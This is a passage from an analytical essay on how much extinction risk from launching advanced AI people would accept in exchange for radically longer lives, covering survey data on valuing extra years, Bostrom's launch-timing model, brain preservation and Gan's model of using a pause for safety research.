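We can use these answers to build a small version of the launch decision. Doctors must give a treatment to all of the patients or none, and it either kills everyone or gives everyone a year of excellent health in place of a year in their present state. If we treat the answers about time as utilities, more than two-thirds of the patients would accept a risk of at most about 8%. The 6% have a V of at least 25 and would accept a risk of 96% or more. If each patient's present year counts as 1, the average V is at least 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25, or 2.44, so an unnormalized sum would allow a risk of at least 59%. Range normalization would allow 19%.

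The conversion is rough because people who would give up some of their remaining life for better health might not accept a corresponding risk of death. Still, a small group can dominate this sum even if no one has unusual hopes for the future. These patients have high gain ratios because their present lives seem so bad to them, and few people would call them utility monsters.

### How fast extra years lose value

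Health economists have used similar questions to estimate how quickly extra years lose value. Bostrom draws on this research when he assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed two groups of Spanish adults for *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, an early version of one of the studies he cites.

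The first group, of 977 people, imagined spending ten years in various states of ill health and then dying, and said how many years in full health would be equally good. The second group, of 300, compared mixtures of good and bad health that differed only in the first year, with nine years of full health to follow. If people value every stretch of time equally, the first group's answers should predict the second's, but they did not for 34 of the 41 health states tested.

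Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues then looked for the curve that best reconciled the two groups. A power of 0.65 left no significant mismatch for 32 of the 41 states, while an exponential curve, which has a ceiling, did so for only ten. Earlier studies had found average powers from 0.74 to 1.03. A power above 1 means that each extra year is worth more than the one before.

These differences are small over ten years but large over centuries. With a power of 0.65, 1,400 years are worth 10 times as much as 40, and with a power of 1.03 they are worth 39 times as much. If 1% of the population had a gain ratio (V) of 10 and everyone else had a V of 1.05, the social cutoff would be 12%. It would be 30% if the 1% had a V of 39.

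There is no reason to think that a curve fitted to ten years holds for 1,400, and Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues themselves call for tests over longer periods. Their questions also involved no chance of dying, so the answers reflect impatience and the lower value of later years, but not how people feel about risking their lives.

One survey did cover longer lifespans, though for whole populations. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes unpublished research in which 198 members of the British public chose between possible future worlds. 69% preferred 2 million people living 100 years to 64 million living 75, although the larger population would live 24 times as many years in total. This preference for longer lives began to reverse at around 150 years. When the smaller population lived 200 years, only 52% preferred it to a larger one.

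This is some evidence that people see less value in adding years beyond 150. But the respondents were judging how many strangers should exist, not how long they wanted to live themselves. Someone might think a world of 200-year-olds has too few people and still want to live to 200.

### The question that surveys have not asked

No sound study or poll seems to have asked people what risk of human extinction they would accept for a much longer life. That includes polls of transhumanists, who want to overcome the limits of human biology through technology, and of the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. The available figures come from individuals. Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions, for example, and one reader told Haggstrom that 1% was perfectly acceptable. These figures and Haggstrom's guess about the average person are no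 substitute for a survey.

People in these circles more often discuss how likely a catastrophe is than how much risk they would accept. At a machine learning conference in 2025, nablatheta asked 21 people to estimate the likelihood and got a median of 10% and an average of 19%.

A useful survey would have to separate the risk to the respondent from the risk to everyone. Suppose that, in exchange for 1,400 healthy years, a woman would accept at most a 50% chance of her own death, but at most a 1% chance that everyone dies. Her first answer implies a V of 2, and both answers together imply that she values humanity's survival at 98 ordinary lives. The survey would also have to specify whether respondents' family and friends would live as long as they did, since many people would not want to outlive them by a thousand years.

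It would also have to ask about several lifespans. The table gives the cutoffs for two people who each expect 40 more years and care only about their own lives. One has Bostrom's power curve, and the other has bounded utility with a τ of 100 years.

| Years offered | Cutoff with the power curve | Cutoff with bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40% | 40% |
| 400 | 82% | 66% |
| 1,400 | 93% | 67% |
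| 40,000 | 99.4% | 67% |

These two people would give the same answer about doubling their remaining years but could give different answers about 400 years. To answer the second question, though, both would have to imagine a life that nobody has lived, so their answers might be little more than guesses.

### Very large and unlimited values

Even a well-designed survey would have trouble identifying the people who most affect an unnormalized sum. If 1% of the public have a V of 10,000, a poll of 500 people would include about five of them, and mistakes and jokes could easily produce as many false answers. In one of nablatheta's polls, 5% of respondents identified Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a musician, an actor or a member of Congress. If a similar share ticked "99.99%" without meaning it, the estimated social cutoff would be close to 100%.

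A larger sample would reduce chance variation but not the share of careless answers. Respondents would also need to distinguish a 99% risk from a 99.99% one. Wording can change answers even to much easier questions. When nablatheta asked whether the world would be better if everyone could work on whatever they liked and still live well, with robots doing the rest, 51% said it would. When magic provided the goods instead, support fell to 38%. If people knew the survey would influence AI policy, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

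No questionnaire can establish that a person places unlimited value on longer life. Someone might accept a higher risk for every longer lifespan on a list that ended at a million years, but their utility could still level off at two million years. Asking about higher risks doesn't settle the matter either. A person who accepts a 99.9999% chance of extinction has a V of at least a million, which could be finite or infinite. If the pollster raised the risk to 99.99999%, someone with a large enough finite V would still accept it.

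## Whether an unlimited wish to live favours faster AI

Ben accepts a 99% risk because his only alternative is that nobody ever launches the system. If the developers can launch later, after making it safer, he loses the long life by turning down today's launch only if he dies before the later one. Most people under sixty are unlikely to die during that wait, so those who most want to live for centuries may have good reason to wait.

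### Now or in ten years

Someone to whom a very long life is worth almost everything should prefer the launch date that gives them the best chance of living that long. If developers launch AI now, that chance is one minus the risk from launching today. If they wait, it is the person's chance of surviving the delay multiplied by one minus the risk from launching later.

Suppose ten years of safety research would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. An immediate launch gives everyone an 80% chance of surviving it. Waiting is better for anyone with more than an 89% chance (0.8/0.9) of living another ten years. At the death rate Bostrom uses for healthy young adults, about 0.07% a year, a 25-year-old has about a 99.3% chance of reaching 35. In the United States, about 97% of 40-year-olds live to 50, and roughly 40% of 80-year-olds live to 90.

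| | Chance of surviving ten years | Chance of a long life, launch now | Chance of a long life, launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 25-year-old | 99.3% | 80% | 89% |
| Ben, aged 40 | 97% | 80% | 87% |
| 80-year-old | 40% | 80% | 36% |

Ben would accept a 99% risk if the alternative were never launching, but in this case he should turn down a 20% risk. The 80-year-old should want the launch today. For Americans, the age at which launching today becomes the better choice is somewhere in the late fifties.

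The 25-year-old would prefer to wait even if safety improved slowly. A fall in risk from 20% to 19.4% would justify a ten-year wait. At the same 20% risk today, the 80-year-old would not wait ten years even for a perfectly safe launch, because they have only a 40% chance of living that long. They would wait only if today's risk were very high. If the risk were 70% now and 10% in ten years, launching now would give them a 30% chance of being alive after the launch, and waiting would give them 36%.

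New treatments would also take time to arrive after a launch. If they took ten years, an immediate launch would give the 80-year-old a 32% chance of a long life, not 80%. Postponing the launch would still lower that chance, since the person would then have to live to 100 to receive the treatments.

Two other dangers could change the 25-year-old's mind about waiting. If the world faced a 1% risk each year of some other catastrophe that killed everyone, waiting would give an 81% chance of a long life, barely better than launching. Bostrom also warns that the delay could become permanent, either because a temporary pause became a ban or because decision-makers kept putting off the launch. If the chance of this were above about 10%, the 25-year-old should prefer to launch now. An enthusiast could therefore want a ten-year delay and still oppose a campaign for a pause.

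### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's timing model lets the developers choose any launch date. People die at a yearly rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. A launch after t years gives an expected remaining life of

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance of success and the life expectancy that follows. The total is highest at

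t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the best delays are as follows.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
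| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the optimal delays are short. Fast safety research soon makes the risk small, while very slow research reduces it too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait. Long delays are best when the initial risk is high and safety research makes slow but steady progress.

Making life after AI better shortens the delays, but only up to a point. Even for an infinitely valuable future, the model recommends an immediate launch only if the risk is below

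(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount future years. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year and people don't discount, this limit is 19%. If it achieves nothing, the limit is 100%, as in the choice between now and never. Someone with an unlimited wish to live therefore accepts almost any risk only when waiting would not make the launch safer.

Impatience raises the limit to 34% at a 3% discount rate, because the person minds each year without the better life. Bostrom notes that discounting lowers the limit when AI would make life longer but no better, because the added years are far off and so count for less.

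The limit also depends heavily on age. A healthy 25-year-old, whose death rate is 0.07%, has a limit of 0.7%, which is lower than the 1% that Ana would accept if the alternative were never to launch. If today's risk were 20%, the 25-year-old would want to wait until their mid-forties, when the risk would be under 3%. An 80-year-old, whose death rate is about 5.5%, has a limit of about 34%.

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, worried that selfish actors who value their own survival would have reason to take riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. This is clearly true of old people, whose yearly risk of dying from ageing is much higher than humanity's yearly risk of extinction. It is hardly true of a healthy 25-year-old, whose selfish reasons to wait before deploying AGI would be nearly as strong as humanity's if humanity faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from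 causes other than AI.

Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of delay. He chose a death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives a life expectancy of 40 years, but at that constant rate, 22% of people would die within ten years. At the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 8% of the people now alive would die in that time. In the example where waiting ten years cuts the risk from 20% to 10%, launching now gives the average person an 80% chance of a long life. Waiting gives them a 70% chance at Bostrom's death rate but 83% at the actual rate, so using the actual rate changes the recommendation from launching now to waiting. Bostrom does advise readers not to fixate on his specific numbers.

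A more detailed version of the model separates building a very capable system from deploying it. Researchers might make the system safer much faster once they can study the finished version. Bostrom assumes that they cut the risk by 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year, compared with 5% or 10% a year before the system exists. The best pause before deployment is then usually between a few months and a few years.

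If developers can also speed up the work before the pause, they often should. In one scenario, the system is ten years away, an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk, and safety research cuts that risk by 5% a year until the system is ready. The model's best plan is to build the system at once, if that were possible, and deploy it 1.3 years later. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It supports faster AI in one sense, but only if safety research advances rapidly during the pause and developers can study the finished system without losing control of it.

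### Young and old enthusiasts in one sum

The unnormalized sum can magnify a preference for waiting as well as a preference for launching early. Suppose one person in a hundred has a V of 10,000 and the rest have a V of 1.05. They must choose between launching now at a 20% risk and launching in ten years at a 10% risk. If the person with the high V is a healthy 25-year-old, waiting raises their expected utility by about 940. If that person is 80, waiting lowers it by 4,400. The other 99 can gain or lose at most 104 between them, so the sum favours waiting in the first case and launching now in the second, whatever they prefer.

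If there are enthusiasts of both ages, one 80-year-old counts for nearly as much as five 25-year-olds, because the old lose much more from the delay than the young gain. If they all have the same V, the sum favours waiting only when more than about 82% of them are young. If they instead value years equally and we give everyone's remaining life a utility of 1, the old have a higher V because they have fewer years left, and an even smaller share of old enthusiasts could tip the sum against waiting.

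Range normalization would stop a few enthusiasts from overruling the majority, but it would not settle the disagreement between young and old enthusiasts. On a scale from death at 0 to a long life at 1, waiting is a gain of about 0.09 for the young enthusiast and a loss of 0.44 for the old one. The old person still has more at stake in the timing, and a planner who wanted to ignore that difference would need a reason other than the size of V.

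Prioritarians, who give priority to the worst off, already have a reason to favour an earlier launch for the sake of the old and sick. Bostrom adds that if radical life extension would arrive anyway in, say, thirty years, people who would die before then are especially unlucky, because they would just miss out while many others lived for centuries. Prioritarians would then have a stronger reason to hurry on their behalf, even though the prospect of life extension would give everyone else a stronger reason to wait.

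### Longer lives before the launch

If medicine lowered death rates before the launch, everyone would be less likely to die while waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Postponing AI for fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as postponing it for less than ten years now.

The table gives his results for a system that is ready today, with early safety research moving as fast as in the detailed model. He assumes here that a successful launch would make each year of life twice as good, and that each extra year adds less value than the one before.

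| Risk if launched today | Best pause, death rate doubles to 5% | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Death rate falls to 0.07% | Death rate falls to 0.07%, lower discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 7 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

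The last column uses a discount rate of 1.5% a year and the others use 3%. At 3%, a steep fall in the death rate does not change the best pause when the risk is 20%, because people still want the better life soon. At 1.5%, they would wait about five years. The last column best describes someone who cares about living for a very long time and doesn't mind when the improvements come.

Bostrom thinks death rates are more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly around the time such a system becomes possible. New medicines need clinical trials and then take years to reach most of the world, whereas AI slightly less advanced than that system could quickly help someone make a biological weapon or start a war. He expects a medical breakthrough before the launch mainly if the system is still several decades away.

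DaystarEld, a commenter on Bostrom's paper, objected that it never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a fair complaint, since the probability of a breakthrough could matter as much as the pace of safety research, which Bostrom models in great detail. He admits that a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably, yet his main tables leave it out. DaystarEld also thought the paper took the viewpoint of someone over sixty with cancer, not of everyone alive today. That is overstated, because Bostrom discusses how the best date differs between people, but the death rate he uses, 2.5% a year, is roughly that of an American in their early seventies.

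### Brain preservation

DaystarEld also noticed that the paper does not mention cryonics. In 2026 the neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston published an essay, *Brain Preservation as Existential Risk Reduction*, which the Cryonics Society calls speculative commentary. He proposes using chemicals or extreme cold to preserve the brains of dying people until medicine can revive them. He argues that society would feel less pressure to take risks with AI for quick cures if the dying had a plausible way to reach future medicine.

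To see how much difference this could make, suppose the developers either launch now or hold off for good, and a person who dies has a chance q of revival into an equally long life. Holding off is then worth 1 + qV, for the ordinary life and the chance of a long one afterwards. Launching is worth (1 − p)V, so the cutoff is

1 − q − 1/V.

When V is very large, the highest acceptable risk is almost exactly 1 − q. Someone with a V of 10,000 would accept a risk of up to 99.99% without preservation, 75% if q were 25%, and 60% if q were 40%. The same arithmetic applies to a cure for ageing that arrives without superintelligence. A person with a 30% chance of living to benefit from such a cure should refuse any launch with a risk above about 70%.

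If the 1% of enthusiasts with a V of 10,000 had a 25% chance of revival, and nobody else wanted preservation, the social cutoff would fall from 99% to 74%. That would rule out the most extreme gambles, but the cutoff would still be far above the 4.8% that the majority would accept.

Zeleznikow-Johnston cites two surveys that he and his colleagues ran. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists about a brain preserved under ideal conditions. Their median estimates were a 41% chance that someone could in theory recover at least some long-term memories from it, and a 40% chance that someone could in theory use it to build a computer emulation that reproduced the original brain's long-term memory. Answers on recovering memories clustered around 10% and 75%. Only 7% to 12% of the scientists invited responded.

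The second survey, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026), questioned 334 American doctors. They imagined a patient whose brain was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with its structure intact down to the connections between cells. The doctors gave a median probability of 25.5% that enough of the patient's memory and personality would survive for revival to be technologically possible, even in the distant future. Asked about preservation in general, 28% thought it could plausibly lead to revival and 47% found this implausible.

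Neither survey estimates q. To be revived, a patient also needs good preservation in practice, an organization that keeps the brain safe for decades or longer, a working method of revival, and people willing to use it. If the doctors' 25% is right and each of these four conditions has a 50% chance of being met, q is under 2% and the enthusiast's cutoff is back above 98%. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that preservation can legally begin only after the heart has stopped, so the brain may deteriorate first. One of these three researchers works for a foundation that promotes preservation.

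Revival technology may depend on advanced AI. The neuroscientists' median estimate for the first emulation of a human brain was 2125, and if superintelligence is the only realistic way to do it sooner, never building it would leave preserved people waiting a very long time. Some of the doctors doubted that a revived patient would be the same person. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper sympathetic to preservation, says it is unresolved whether an intact brain structure is enough to preserve memory and identity. The paper cites an experiment in which worms still remembered what they had learned before being frozen and revived. But the worms have about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human, and no independent group has repeated the experiment.

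Preservation also does little for the people in the greatest hurry. The developers can launch now at a 20% risk or wait ten years and launch at a 10% risk. If they wait, a 25% chance of revival raises the 80-year-old's chance of a long life from 36% to 50%, but launching now gives an 80% chance. Waiting would be better for the 80-year-old only if the chance of revival were above about 81%.

Few people may want preservation anyway. In *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users’ sentiments towards cryopreservation*, Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021) found that 20% of 1,487 American internet users were interested in signing up and 6% had decided to do so. Even 6% would be millions of Americans, whereas organizations worldwide have preserved several hundred people. Those who most want longer lives are probably more willing than most to be preserved, so preservation might still influence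 the small group that matters most in an unnormalized sum. However, preservation would not slow AI companies down if they are hurrying for profit or to beat their rivals.

### What developers do with the delay

Waiting helps only if safety research makes the system safer, and nobody knows how productive that research is. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who wants to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and have AI development reach each milestone no more than a year late, so that a rival cannot catch up. In his main scenario, the most dangerous stage of development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of irreversible loss of human control.

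In Gan's solution, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops AI along the same path it would have followed at full speed. Because computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can spend the rest on more safety research. If that research is just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the risk falls to 8%.

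With a reduction that large, even the 80-year-old should want to wait. Their chance of surviving one more year is about 94%, so if we count a loss of control as fatal, the delay would raise their chance of a long life from 25% to about 86%. The amount of risk removed by each year of delay can therefore matter more than a person's age.

However, the scenario is only an illustration. Its figures for the risk and the productivity of safety research come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calculates that no policy could meet both limits if the research were less than 57% as productive as those judgments imply.

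A pause can also fail because of how developers use it. Gan distinguishes the danger of building a more powerful system from the danger of running the current one, and a pause suspends only the first. If developers spent the pause serving customers and did no safety research, the next system would be just as dangerous when they resumed, and everybody would have faced extra months of risk from the current one. A 25-year-old who wanted to live for centuries should oppose such a pause but welcome one that put the computing power into safety research, provided the research worked.
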